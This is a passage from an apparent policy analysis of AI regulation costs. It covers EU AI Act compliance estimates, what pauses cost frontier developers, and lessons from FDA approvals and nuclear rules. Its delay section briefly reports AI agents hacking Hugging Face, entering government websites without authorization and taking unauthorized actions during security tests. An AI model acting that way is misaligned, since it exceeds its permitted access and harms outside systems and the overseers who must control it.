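The total is €29,277 a year, or 17% of €170,000. It applies to a company that makes a "high-risk" product, such as software that grades students, and that previously did none of the required work. Renda and colleagues expected existing good practice and learning over time to cut the cost by about 36% by 2025, to about 11% of €170,000. They also assumed that only a tenth of AI products would count as high-risk.

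The estimate may also be too low because it leaves out the fees of outside lawyers and consultants, which vary a lot between companies, and certification, which would cost another €16,800 to €23,000 per product. In *The AI Act*, Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues (2022) reviewed the method for small and medium-sized firms and reran it using the value of research and development instead of the AI's market value.

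A percentage calculated for one size of project is a poor guide to another when much of the cost is fixed, so the 17% does not apply to a frontier model. Applying it to The Future Society's €1.99 billion model would give a compliance cost of €339 million, about 240 times The Future Society's own estimate. Using the €29,277 itself would give 0.0015% of the model's cost, which is too low because a frontier model needs far more testing than a €170,000 product.

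The figures became widely known through the Center for Data Innovation, part of the pro-industry think tank ITIF. In a 2021 report, the Center claimed that the Act would add a 17% overhead to all AI spending. Mueller wrote in its press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, that a typical small or mid-sized firm using a high-risk system would face costs of up to €400,000.

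Three members of the original study team, Laurer, Renda and Yeung, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), published by their Brussels think tank, CEPS. They pointed out that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems, and in full only to companies starting from nothing. They thought the center had reached €400,000 by adding their top estimate for setting up a quality management system, €330,000, to the €71,400 for a year's upkeep. A company that already had such a system would not pay to set one up, and several products could share one system.

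ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Mueller defended the figure by saying that a quality management system does cost hundreds of thousands of euros. Commission staff replied that most companies making AI systems already had one, so counting it would be "misleading". Both could be right, because a maker of medical devices will usually have a quality system, while a new software company may not.

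Two groups have used the same €330,000 figure to support opposite arguments. The Future Society divided it by the cost of a frontier model and got a tiny fraction, while the Center for Data Innovation presented it as the burden on a small business.

Academic papers still repeat both figures without this background. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) says that bringing some AI "systems and models" into compliance could cost €400,000, which extends a figure about high-risk products to models. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) applies the 17% to compliance assessments that cost €7,500 each, although €7,500 is about 4% of the original €170,000.

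*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) repeated both figures. It took the 17% from the CEPS article that complained about its misuse, and the €400,000 from *Voices from the Frontline* (Koh, Grosse and Apruzzese, 2024), which reported interviews with 21 companies about their views of the Act and was not intended to measure its cost. Bill Marino is an author of all three papers that repeat the figures, so they are not independent confirmations.

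Newer industry figures also concern high-risk products. In *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), who heads the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, put the cost for a 50-person firm at €320,000 to €600,000 initially and up to €150,000 a year afterward. That would be a heavy burden for such a firm, but it doesn't show what Google or OpenAI would pay.

### Official hours and AI-generated hours

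Governments usually estimate compliance costs by guessing how many hours the work will take and multiplying by a wage. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, suggests that these guesses are too low. Rinehart asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as a compliance officer at a regulated company and estimate the hours for three rules. Two were California privacy rules, on risk assessments and on automated decisions. The third, a federal rule proposed under President Biden's since-rescinded executive order, would have required developers of advanced models to report to the Department of Commerce every quarter. The table gives the hours per company in the first year.

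| Rule | Official estimate | Claude and Grok | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| California risk assessment | 120 | 400–580 | 90–250 |
| California automated decisions | 240–360 | 450–730 | 80–300 |
| Federal reporting on large models | 333 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) | 280 |

Rinehart concluded that officials systematically underestimate the work. The first-year estimates only partly support this, since ChatGPT's was below the official figure for the federal rule and ranged from below to above it for the risk assessment. The models' estimates agreed more for later years of the California rules. Officials expected a risk assessment to take 18 to 36 hours in each year after the first, while the estimates from Claude and Grok were 150 to 240 hours and ChatGPT's was 40 to 150.

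The federal rule is the only one of the three aimed at frontier developers, but its official estimate is uncertain. The Department of Commerce estimated a total of 5,000 hours a year for zero to 15 companies. Rinehart divided that total by 15, which gives about 333 hours per company. Dividing it by five gives 1,000, which is close to Claude's answer. Trade groups including the US Chamber of Commerce said 5,000 hours was much too low, and the head of a cryptocurrency payments company guessed that each firm would spend $570,000 to $815,500 a year.

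All these sums are small for a frontier developer. Claude's 1,140 hours would cost about $450,000 even at $395 an hour, the highest market rate Rinehart quotes. Anthropic spent that much on compute and infrastructure about every six minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

The cost per company is also modest under the California rules, and the large totals come from the number of companies. Officials estimated that a first-year risk assessment would take 120 hours at $56.40 an hour, or $6,768. Across all 52,326 businesses subject to the state's privacy law, that comes to $354 million.

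The AI-generated hours deserve little weight as measurements. Rinehart did not compare them with records of the time companies spent, so we can't tell whether 120 or 580 is closer to the truth. The models' estimates for the federal rule differed by a factor of four. They probably also reflect what law firms and consultants write about compliance, and those firms have an interest in making it sound laborious. Rinehart took the idea from research that used interviews to simulate 1,052 real people and then checked the simulations against those people. He did no interviews and no such check for his own test, and he called all the estimates "heroic" and the models' answers a "gut check".

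He has a stronger case against the official numbers. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 200 official paperwork estimates in 2018. One was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Errors in both directions suggest official estimates are unreliable, but they do not show the true cost is usually higher. Time records from companies that have completed California's risk assessments would be a much better check on both methods.

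## What does a delay cost a developer?

For the largest developers, a delay probably costs more than direct compliance work. A six-week delay could cost Anthropic roughly $800 million, while the higher estimate of its direct compliance costs was $182 million for a whole year. But the $800 million figure depends heavily on how many customers leave, and the delays of 2026 have had no clear effect on any developer's revenue.

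### The three parts of the cost

A delay costs a developer money through its chips, its sales and its rivals:

*D = K × t × (1 − u) + P × t + L*

Part of the cost of a delay is idle or less useful compute, which costs the developer *K × t × (1 − u)*. *K* is the weekly cost of the affected chips, *t* is the length of the delay in weeks, and *u* is the value of what the chips do during the delay as a fraction of the value of the work planned for them. This part of the cost is *K × t* if the chips sit idle (*u* = 0) and zero if they do equally valuable work (*u* = 1).

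By postponing revenue, a delay of *t* weeks costs the developer up to *P × t*, where *P* is the extra profit the new model would have earned each week. The developer loses the full amount if a better model will replace the new one on the same date regardless of the delay, because the new one then has fewer weeks to sell. If the model sells for just as long as planned, only later, the developer loses little more than interest. Anthropic's junior debt seems to yield about 8.5% a year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so interest over a six-week delay is about 1% of the postponed profit. Models go out of date within months, so the loss is probably closer to the full *P × t*.

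*L* is the profit the developer loses after the delay ends because customers switched to rivals and did not come back. It has no simple formula, but it probably grows faster than the delay does, since a customer who would wait two weeks for a better model may not wait three months.

### Delays that developers chose

Anthropic and OpenAI both held back models or training in 2026, though no law required it. The longest delay was for Mythos, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for the public and held back from February to June. In October, Amodei wrote that this had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical blog post about Anthropic's safety claims. Anthropic did give about 200 organizations early access by invitation.

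In August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It did so after its agents hacked Hugging Face and early evidence suggested that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability in the company's own safety rules. Smaller training runs and tests continued, as did other research and work on customer products. Engineers moved safety projects into the newly secured systems first, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The Indian Express reported that the company's largest planned run was still on hold in mid-September.

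OpenAI said that the work had cost a lot, but gave no total. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the compute for investigating the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, not counting the lost training. OpenAI's new monitoring system will keep using extra compute after the pause, adding about 20% to the compute behind the model activity it monitors. In *Will Anthropic slow down?*, the journalist Alex Heath (2026) called this "a substantial compute tax".

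OpenAI had also decided to slow Astra's release and voluntarily told the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra still reached a limited set of users by mid-September, and Mowshowitz lists it among the reasons Anthropic struggled against its rivals that quarter. The delay evidently did not stop OpenAI from gaining ground, though OpenAI might have gained more without it.

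In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorization. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company said it would restart only when it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI later said the pause ran from September 20 to October 1.

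On September 28, while that pause was still on, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but the company was worried about unauthorized behavior, and its head of safety systems told Beaumont that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI had planned to release it in October. The company released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so customers waited a few weeks longer for an upgrade. OpenAI does not publish quarterly accounts, so outsiders can't tell how much revenue it lost.

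Anthropic also paused some training over the summer after its agents took unauthorized actions during security tests. It stopped its higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks and suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. It moved about 150 product engineers to security and related teams, and its product teams temporarily stopped building new features. Most of the training had resumed by September 1, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). If each engineer costs $500,000 a year, the 150 cost about $6 million a month. The features they would have built may have been worth more.

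Anthropic postponed pretraining without an accident prompting it. Amodei said the company wanted time to protect its model weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). According to Mynavi News, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, mostly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running models, and was moving more than 100 others. It also released new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on November 9.

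Heath guessed in August that a pause like OpenAI's would move a listed company's share price. Anthropic listed on November 19, and its shares rose about 7% on the morning that Amodei published the essay about the delay. Tech Trenches concluded that investors did not see six weeks as a cost, but acknowledged that index funds had to buy the stock that day. Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October prospectus, so the first share price could already have reflected it. The rise is therefore weak evidence of what the delay cost. Outsiders also cannot verify the delay, because only Anthropic knows its original schedule.

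Anthropic's 14-day bar on using new models for capability research should set it back far less, because its researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model made research 10% faster, the bar would set research back about a day and a half each time. Anthropic also judges for itself which projects count as capability research, and Tech Trenches points out that Amodei did not say anyone would check.

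### The delay that the government imposed

On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Department of Commerce issued an export-control order barring foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order followed a report that users could get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it shut off both models worldwide within hours, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on the blog itbb. The shutdown lasted 19 days.

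Anthropic still did better than it had expected in the quarter that ended in June. In May it told investors that revenue could exceed $10.9 billion and that it expected an operating profit of $559 million, according to Verdict's *Anthropic secures $45bn SpaceX deal for Claude AI computing power*. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports actual revenue of $11.56 billion and an operating profit of $974 million. This is weak evidence that the suspension cost little, because the order was in force for only the last 19 days of the quarter and customers could fall back on older Claude models.

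Revenue growth then slowed from 141% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. The suspension may have contributed, but Mowshowitz gives other reasons, including customers' dislike of several Claude models, concerns about how Fable retains their data, stronger competition and seasonal effects. The available figures don't show how much each factor contributed.

Anthropic also warned investors that the government could take similar action again, which could damage its reputation, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). A customer who has built a product on Claude might sign up with a second supplier as a backup, and that loss would not appear in June's revenue.

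A chosen delay is usually cheaper than an imposed one of the same length. The developer can pick a convenient time, warn its staff, find other work for its chips and exempt the projects that matter most. OpenAI let its projects restart one by one, while Anthropic had hours to withdraw two models it was already selling. Developers are also more likely to choose delays they can afford. The costs of the delays chosen in 2026 therefore probably understate the cost of a law that imposed the same number of weeks on every developer at a bad time.

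### A worked example for six weeks

Chips can make a delay expensive because a developer pays for most of them in advance. Anthropic attributes its current revenue per dollar of compute partly to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware. As of September, it planned to spend at least $518 billion on compute, about 80% of which was non-cancellable or payable whether or not it used the chips, according to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.

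Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI gives an upper bound on the compute cost of a six-week delay. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once all of the capacity arrives in December 2026, according to a filing quoted by Hindustan Times. Leaving all of those chips idle for six weeks, or about 1.38 months, would waste about $4.3 billion.

The true figure is lower, because Anthropic would not leave the chips idle. In the filing, it describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Chips that are not pretraining a model can serve waiting customers, run smaller experiments or train an existing model further. They could also replace some of Anthropic's expensive short-term capacity. If the chips earned more from customers than the planned run was worth, *u* would be above 1 and the delay would bring in money at first.

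This flexibility has limits. Anthropic uses four families of chips, and moving work between them probably takes engineering time. It also can't avoid the bill by leaving its SpaceXAI contract, because that requires 90 days' notice. When the contract was worth $1.25 billion a month, PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, estimated that an emergency move off SpaceXAI's chips would cost $3 billion to $5 billion.

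Pretraining would not have used all of these chips either. The $3.1 billion a month is close to Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, about $3.3 billion a month. The last row of the table is instead based on a postponed run that would have used $1 billion of compute over three months, which is at the low end of projections for late 2027.

| Assumption | Compute cost of six weeks |
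|---|---|
| All of SpaceXAI's chips idle (*u* = 0) | $4.3 billion |
| The same chips doing work half as valuable (*u* = 0.5) | $2.1 billion |
| The same chips doing work 80% as valuable (*u* = 0.8) | $0.9 billion |
| Only the chips for a $1 billion run, doing work 80% as valuable | $0.09 billion |

The $4.3 billion is an upper bound only on the cost of this supplier's chips. There are only illustrations for the other two parts of the sum.

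Anthropic took in about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter and kept about 66 cents of each dollar in the first half of the year after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. If the new model would have raised revenue by 5%, a six-week delay would cost about $260 million. If the delay also made Anthropic lose 1% of its revenue to rivals for a year, that would cost another $450 million. With the table's last row, the total is about $800 million, or about 5% of one quarter's revenue.

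The loss to rivals is the largest of these three figures and the hardest to estimate. If Anthropic lost 5% of its revenue to rivals for a year instead of 1%, that loss alone would be $2.2 billion. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In February, Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training if its models' abilities far outstripped its safety work, and an executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. But nine months later Anthropic postponed a major run on its own, so its leaders evidently thought that a six-week delay was acceptable.

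The order of the leading companies also changes quickly. By late October, Mowshowitz considered Anthropic's Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available, only weeks after a quarter in which the company had struggled. A developer that falls behind can recover with its next release, which suggests that the permanent loss from a delay is smaller. But a developer that releases a model six weeks late could miss much of its time in the lead. A rule that made every leading company wait equally would remove most of this loss, and the main remaining harm would be falling behind companies the rule didn't cover.

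### Why an uncertain wait can cost more

A developer can plan around a wait of known length by promising its chips to customers or scheduling a different experiment, and by giving customers a release date. If the wait could end any day, the developer has to keep people and chips ready.

Suppose a developer's chips cost $100 million a week and it must wait exactly six weeks for a regulator. It finds other work for the chips that is 80% as valuable, so it loses $20 million a week, or $120 million in total. Now suppose the regulator will take either two weeks or ten, with equal chances. The average wait is still six weeks, but the developer can only give the chips short jobs that it can interrupt. These are 40% as valuable, so it loses $60 million a week, or $360 million on average. Committing the chips to the more valuable work for all ten weeks would reduce the compute cost to $200 million,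 but the model would be ten weeks late even if the regulator finished in two.

Uncertainty about the length of a delay can also raise a developer's expected loss to rivals. Suppose this loss is $1 million for a one-week delay and grows with the square of the delay. A certain delay of six weeks then costs $36 million. An even chance of two or ten weeks also averages six weeks, but its expected cost is $52 million, because two weeks would cost $4 million and ten weeks $100 million.

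All of these numbers are invented, and no AI developer seems to have published real ones. Still, the open-ended pauses of 2026 fit the argument. OpenAI announced a two-week pause, but as it ended the company's head of safety research said that "we are very far from everything running back to normal", according to Forkast. The June order, which itbb described as "a stop you cannot predict, contest, or rely on", was harder to plan around. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that after the summer pauses Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who runs an AI standards nonprofit, criticized ad hoc decisions to slow down and asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing".

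A review that takes up to six weeks is better for a developer than a fixed wait of six weeks, because the developer can plan for six and sometimes finish early. Uncertainty does harm when a review has no firm end. For example, a developer could plan for Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days, but not for an extension that a regulator could add. The FRONTIER Act's renewable emergency orders would create the same problem, because a developer under one could not safely promise its chips to anyone else or give its customers a date.

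## What did approval before sale do to drugs and medical devices?

American companies have needed a regulator's approval to sell new drugs and high-risk medical devices for decades, so their experience shows how an uncertain wait affects an industry. After Congress tightened the drug rules in 1962, the number of new drugs fell by perhaps 40% to 60%. Waiting has also cost companies far more than the fees they pay for a review. But companies spend much of the wait running trials, some of which they would need anyway to learn whether their products work.

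In May 2026, officials were considering a rule that would require developers to get clearance before releasing some frontier models. Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, compared the idea to a review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs and devices, according to the National Law Review. President Trump set up reviews in June, but they were voluntary.

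### How a drug or device gets approved

A drug company first spends one to six years testing a new compound in the laboratory and on animals, according to the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group. It then asks the FDA for permission to test the drug on people. Phase I trials check safety in a small group, Phase II trials look for signs that the drug works, and Phase III trials test it on many more patients. Finally, the company submits its results and the FDA decides whether the drug is safe and effective. The process often takes a decade or more.

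Most drugs tested on people are abandoned before they reach the market. DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016), in *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*, counted 1,442 drugs that large companies first tested on people between 1995 and 2007. By the end of 2013, the companies had abandoned 576 in Phase I, 492 in Phase II, 78 in Phase III and only 11 after applying for approval, while 103 had reached the market. Drugs rarely fail during the FDA's final review, so the main burden is producing the evidence.

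Medical devices range from bandages to pacemakers, and the FDA sorts them into three classes by risk:

| Class | Example | What the maker must do | FDA's target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Bandages | Register and follow general manufacturing standards | None, usually |
| II | Daily-wear soft contact lenses | Show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale | 90 days |
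| III | Pacemakers | Prove safety and effectiveness, usually with trials on patients | 320 days |

The trials take much longer than the FDA's targets suggest. Rising and Moscovitch (2015), in *Characteristics of Pivotal Trials and FDA Review of Innovative Devices*, studied 27 devices for serious unmet medical needs and found that the main trial took a median of three years. The FDA can also stop the clock when it asks a company for more information, as *Turning Neural Prosthetics Into Viable Products* explains, so it can meet its target while the company waits much longer.

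*FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation* (2010) surveyed more than 200 device companies. They reported that, from first contact with the FDA, it took an average of 31 months to get a Class II device cleared and 54 months to get a Class III device approved, compared with 7 and 11 months in Europe.

Those companies were mostly young firms with a reason to make the FDA look slow. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a review of the research, cites another industry-linked study that found a gap of about three years for Class III devices but only about four months for Class II. By 2010 the Class II gap had fallen to 18 days. Europe has since slowed too. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a November 2026 review, puts the average assessment there at 19 to 22 months.

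*Effects of the Medical Device User Fee and Modernization Act* (Sun and Ferguson, 2016) reports that companies in the 2010 survey attributed to regulation $24 million of the $31 million cost of bringing a Class II device to market, and $75 million of the nearly $100 million cost for a Class III device, or around 75% in each case. By contrast, direct compliance work would probably cost the largest AI developers less than 1% of their research spending, and no AI rule now in force requires anything like a clinical trial.

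### Fewer new drugs after 1962

Before 1962, a company had to show the FDA only that a new drug was safe, and the agency had at most 180 days to object. Then European mothers who had taken the drug thalidomide gave birth to deformed babies. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law, but the case still pushed Congress to require proof that a drug worked, remove the 180-day limit and give the FDA control over how companies ran their trials.

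Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted drugs with a chemical formula that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970, a fall of 61%.

The decline had already begun before the law took effect. Companies introduced 63 such drugs in 1959 and only 27 in the last year before the law. If 27 a year had become normal, the later fall to 16.1 a year would be only 40%.

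Peltzman anticipated this and built a model that predicted the number of new drugs from the number of prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already introduced. Fitted to data from 1948 to 1962, the model reproduced the early decline almost exactly, which suggests that market conditions caused it. For the period after the law, it predicted 41 new drugs a year, about 25 more than companies introduced. Peltzman concluded that the law caused the whole difference.

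Fifteen years of data is not much to base an eight-year forecast on. Peltzman's comparison with Britain is more persuasive, because a worldwide shortage of ideas should have affected both countries. In 1960 and 1961, the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain. From 1966 to 1971 it introduced 0.52 times as many, so the ratio fell by 54%. Peltzman thought this understated the effect, since British companies also sold in America and would skip drugs that weren't worth the cost of American approval.

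Development also became slower and more expensive. According to a 1985 account from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, a new drug cost an estimated $24 million by 1976, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s, and took most of a decade to develop instead of a couple of years. Grabowski and Vernon found in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* that innovation became more concentrated in large multinational companies over the same period.

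Fewer drugs would be a good result if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman tested this by looking at how demand for new drugs changed over time. If companies had been fooling doctors before 1962, doctors should have learned from experience and cut back on those drugs faster than on drugs approved under the new law. He found that patients lost far more from the missing drugs than they saved by avoiding ineffective ones, and estimated the net harm as equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on drug purchases. But his calculation left out safety, so it gives no value to preventing another thalidomide, and preventing disasters is the main purpose of the rules on frontier AI.

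### What the waiting costs

DiMasi and colleagues produced the best-known estimate of what a new drug costs, using confidential data from ten companies on 106 drugs. Including failures, the companies spent an average of $1,395 million per approved drug, in 2013 dollars. The researchers then added the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited, at 10.5% a year above inflation, so a dollar spent ten years before approval counts as $2.71. This raised the total by 83%, to $2,558 million, as if a company had spent all the money at once and waited six years for approval.

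Love (2016), in *The 2016 Tufts estimates of the risk adjusted out-of-pocket costs*, disputed the data. He runs an advocacy group that campaigns on drug prices, while drug companies help fund the Tufts University center where DiMasi works. Love's main objections were:

- The study did not disclose how many patients were in the trials or what each patient cost.
- It had no project-level data on spending before human trials, so it assumed that this stage made up 30.8% of the total. That assumption supplies $430 million of the $1,395 million.
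- It left out government subsidies, such as a 50% tax credit for trials of drugs for rare diseases.

Love checked the study's figure of $339 million for average trial spending on a successful drug against an industry-sponsored report, which put the cost of a trial at $36,500 per patient. At that rate, $339 million would pay for about 9,300 patients. He points out that the FDA approves most cancer drugs based on trials of a few hundred or a few thousand patients.

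Two newer studies used other data and got lower totals. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* built its estimate from average costs, trial lengths and failure rates. Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025) avoided confidential data in *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*. They took research spending from the public accounts of 268 companies, divided it by the time patients spent in those companies' trials, and applied this rate to 38 drugs approved in 2019.

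| Study | Before pricing the wait | After pricing the wait | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiMasi and colleagues, failures included | $1,395M | $2,558M | 83% |
| *Costs of Drug Development*, failures included | $516M | $879M | 70% |
| Mulcahy and colleagues, failures not yet included | $369M | $525M | 42% |

Including the cost of failed drugs raised Mulcahy and colleagues' average to $1.31 billion. A few expensive drugs pull that average up, and the median was $708 million. Their waiting cost is lower partly because they assumed a return of 8.1% a year. Their method probably also shortens the wait, because it spreads early laboratory spending over the later period when patients were in trials.

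None of the three studies separates the delay that the FDA causes from the time a careful company would take anyway. The increases in the table are therefore upper limits on the cost of waiting for approval.

Long trials also affect which drugs companies choose to develop. Budish, Roin and Williams studied this in cancer research (*Do firms underinvest in long-term research?*, 2015). Cancer trials often have to last until researchers can tell whether patients live longer, which takes less time for late-stage cancers than for early-stage cancers or prevention. Patents have a fixed length and companies usually file them before trials begin, so a longer trial leaves fewer years of protected sales. A 20-year patent filed just before a 5-year trial leaves 15 years of protection after the trial, while the same patent filed just before a 12-year trial leaves 8.

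"Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research? Evidence from Cancer Clinical Trials" found that private research money was skewed away from projects that needed long trials, and estimated that this led to a large loss in years of life. It attributed the pattern to patents and companies' impatience, so a faster FDA would not remove it. One remedy it considered was letting trials measure success by signs that appear earlier than survival results.

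### Being first in line

Ariel Stern of Harvard Business School found in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) that the first device of its kind spent 34% longer in review than later ones, an extra 7.2 months. That implies about 28 months for the first device and 21 for later ones. Her data covered 847 approvals between 1977 and 2007, according to OrthoStreams' *What’s the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015). She estimated that the extra delay cost at least 7% of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market.

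Delays in approving new kinds of device came more from the FDA and the company not knowing what evidence would be enough than from the newness of the technology. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* reports that after the FDA published guidance for nine kinds of device, review times for later products fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months. The share of financially constrained companies was 25% to 52% lower among those that went first than among those that followed, which fits the idea that small companies can't afford to go first.

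### When the FDA relaxed its rules

The FDA sometimes moves a whole type of device to a lower class. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) compared these devices with similar ones whose rules stayed the same. The table gives the changes relative to the comparison groups.

| | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Soft contact lenses | Ventilator tubing |
| New patents | More than doubled | Up 62%, but uncertain |
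| Companies entering for the first time | Up 600% | Up 72% |
| Prices of related procedures | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Hospitalizations linked to the devices | No clear change, possibly a rise | Down 61% to 71% |

The 600% increase was from a low base. Before the change, one new company entered a typical device type every ten years, and afterward about seven did. Companies with the least FDA experience increased their applications by about 850%, compared with about 50% for the most experienced, so the old rules probably held back newcomers the most.

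Rogers attributes the surprising fall in hospitalizations to lawsuits. Companies selling Class II devices could often defend themselves in court by pointing to their FDA clearance, and they lost that defense when a device moved to Class I. The improvement was greater among large companies, which have more to lose in a lawsuit. In a 2015 round of deregulation, devices whose makers had no such defense to lose did not become safer.

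The case for relaxing the strictest rules is weaker. Only 12 device types moved from Class III to Class II on the FDA's own initiative, and the agency picked ones it already considered safe enough. Responding to an earlier draft in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, Fiedler described the injury results for this group as mixed and somewhat noisy. Rogers also found that safety improved more for older technologies. His estimates suggest that moving a device type out of Class III makes it safer only once it has been on the market for about 30 years.

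Strict testing can also benefit customers by showing them which products work. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared American and European rules for medical devices. They found that American testing requirements were close to the best balance between better information and faster access, and that Europe would gain from more testing.

### Fees and deadlines

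In 1992, Congress tried to speed up drug reviews by charging companies a fee for each application, and in return the FDA accepted targets for how fast it would decide. Sun and Ferguson cite a study by Philipson and colleagues, which found that review times then fell by an additional 10% a year. At that rate, a two-year review would take about 14 months after five years.

Congress did the same for devices in 2002. The fee for a Class III application rose from an initial $154,000 to $261,388 by 2016. Sun and Ferguson compared review times before and after the change, using 825 Class III applications and 67,491 Class II applications. Before the law passed, review times were falling by 8% a year for Class III and 4.5% a year for Class II. They kept falling afterward, but more slowly. The FDA decided 81% of Class III applications within 320 days in 2006, down from about 90% between 2002 and 2004.

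Sun and Ferguson did not establish why fees worked for drugs and not for devices. Stern's findings suggest one possible reason. Fees pay for more reviewers, but extra reviewers don't help much if nobody has decided what a company needs to prove. That may be harder to decide for devices, which vary much more than drugs do.

### What carries over to AI models

None of the AI laws now in force requires permission to sell, so they are closest to the rules for Class I devices. Only mandatory clearance before release, as Hassett had in mind, would work like Class III approval, so the experience of drug companies is a poor guide to what the current laws will cost.

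Even mandatory clearance would affect AI developers differently from drug companies, because a drug stays the same for years after approval while a developer replaces its models within months. Delay costs a drug company mostly investment returns, but an AI developer's main loss is the sales and customers that could go to rivals, as the delay-cost calculation for Anthropic showed.

A short delay matters more for products with short lives. The 7.2-month delay Stern found used up 16% to 21% of the time a pioneering device could expect to have its market to itself. If an AI model leads its rivals for six months, a delay of four to five and a half weeks would use up the same share. A review that took 320 days, the FDA's target, would last longer than the lead.

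Failure would probably cost AI developers less than it costs drug companies. Only about 12% of drugs that enter human trials win approval, and a company can rarely fix a drug that doesn't work. A developer can retrain a model or replace it with a later version, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

AI regulators would also have weaker evidence. A clinical trial can compare patients who took a drug with patients who didn't. Tests of a frontier model can show whether it has a dangerous ability, but they can't measure the chance of a disaster that has never happened. Like Stern's pioneers, the first developers to seek clearance would have no settled standard to meet. Publishing clear criteria early would probably shorten their wait. Rogers' evidence for lighter rules comes from products that had been on the market for decades, so it doesn't support relaxing the rules for frontier models, which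 can fail in ways that are still being discovered.

Device rules are a better guide than drug rules to handling frequent updates. Of the 19,471 Class III applications in Sun and Ferguson's original data, 18,646 were for smaller changes to devices the FDA had already approved, such as a new manufacturing process. AI regulators could require a full review for a new model and a shorter one for an update. Developers would have a reason to describe large improvements as updates, or to release many small upgrades instead of one big one, much as cancer researchers favored projects with shorter trials.

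## Did safety rules make nuclear power and aircraft more expensive?

Safety rules raised the cost of American nuclear plants. Two recent studies attribute between a fifth and a third of the cost increases they examined to the rules, while an older one attributes much more. Some of the increase came from rules that officials changed after construction had started. In aviation, approval of a new airliner can now take most of a decade. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) saved time on Boeing's 737 MAX by letting Boeing's own staff do much of the checking, and two of those planes then crashed, killing 346 people.

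### Rules that changed during construction

An American utility has traditionally needed two approvals from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a permit to build a reactor and a license to run it. In the 1970s the NRC kept adding requirements between the two approvals. The number of official guides to acceptable design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, according to figures quoted in *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) by IFP, a Washington think tank.

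If a new rule requires a pipe to run through a beam that exists only on paper, an engineer redraws the beam. If the beam is already installed, workers may have to cut a hole in it and strengthen it, or engineers may have to reroute the piping. Other crews may have to stop in the meantime, and a nuclear site can have 5,000 workers. In a 1980 study, workers lost 11 hours a week to missing materials and tools, 8 hours to overcrowding and coordination with other crews, and almost 6 hours to redoing work. The regulator did not cause all of this lost time, but rework probably caused some of the waiting too, because it upsets the order of jobs and deliveries.

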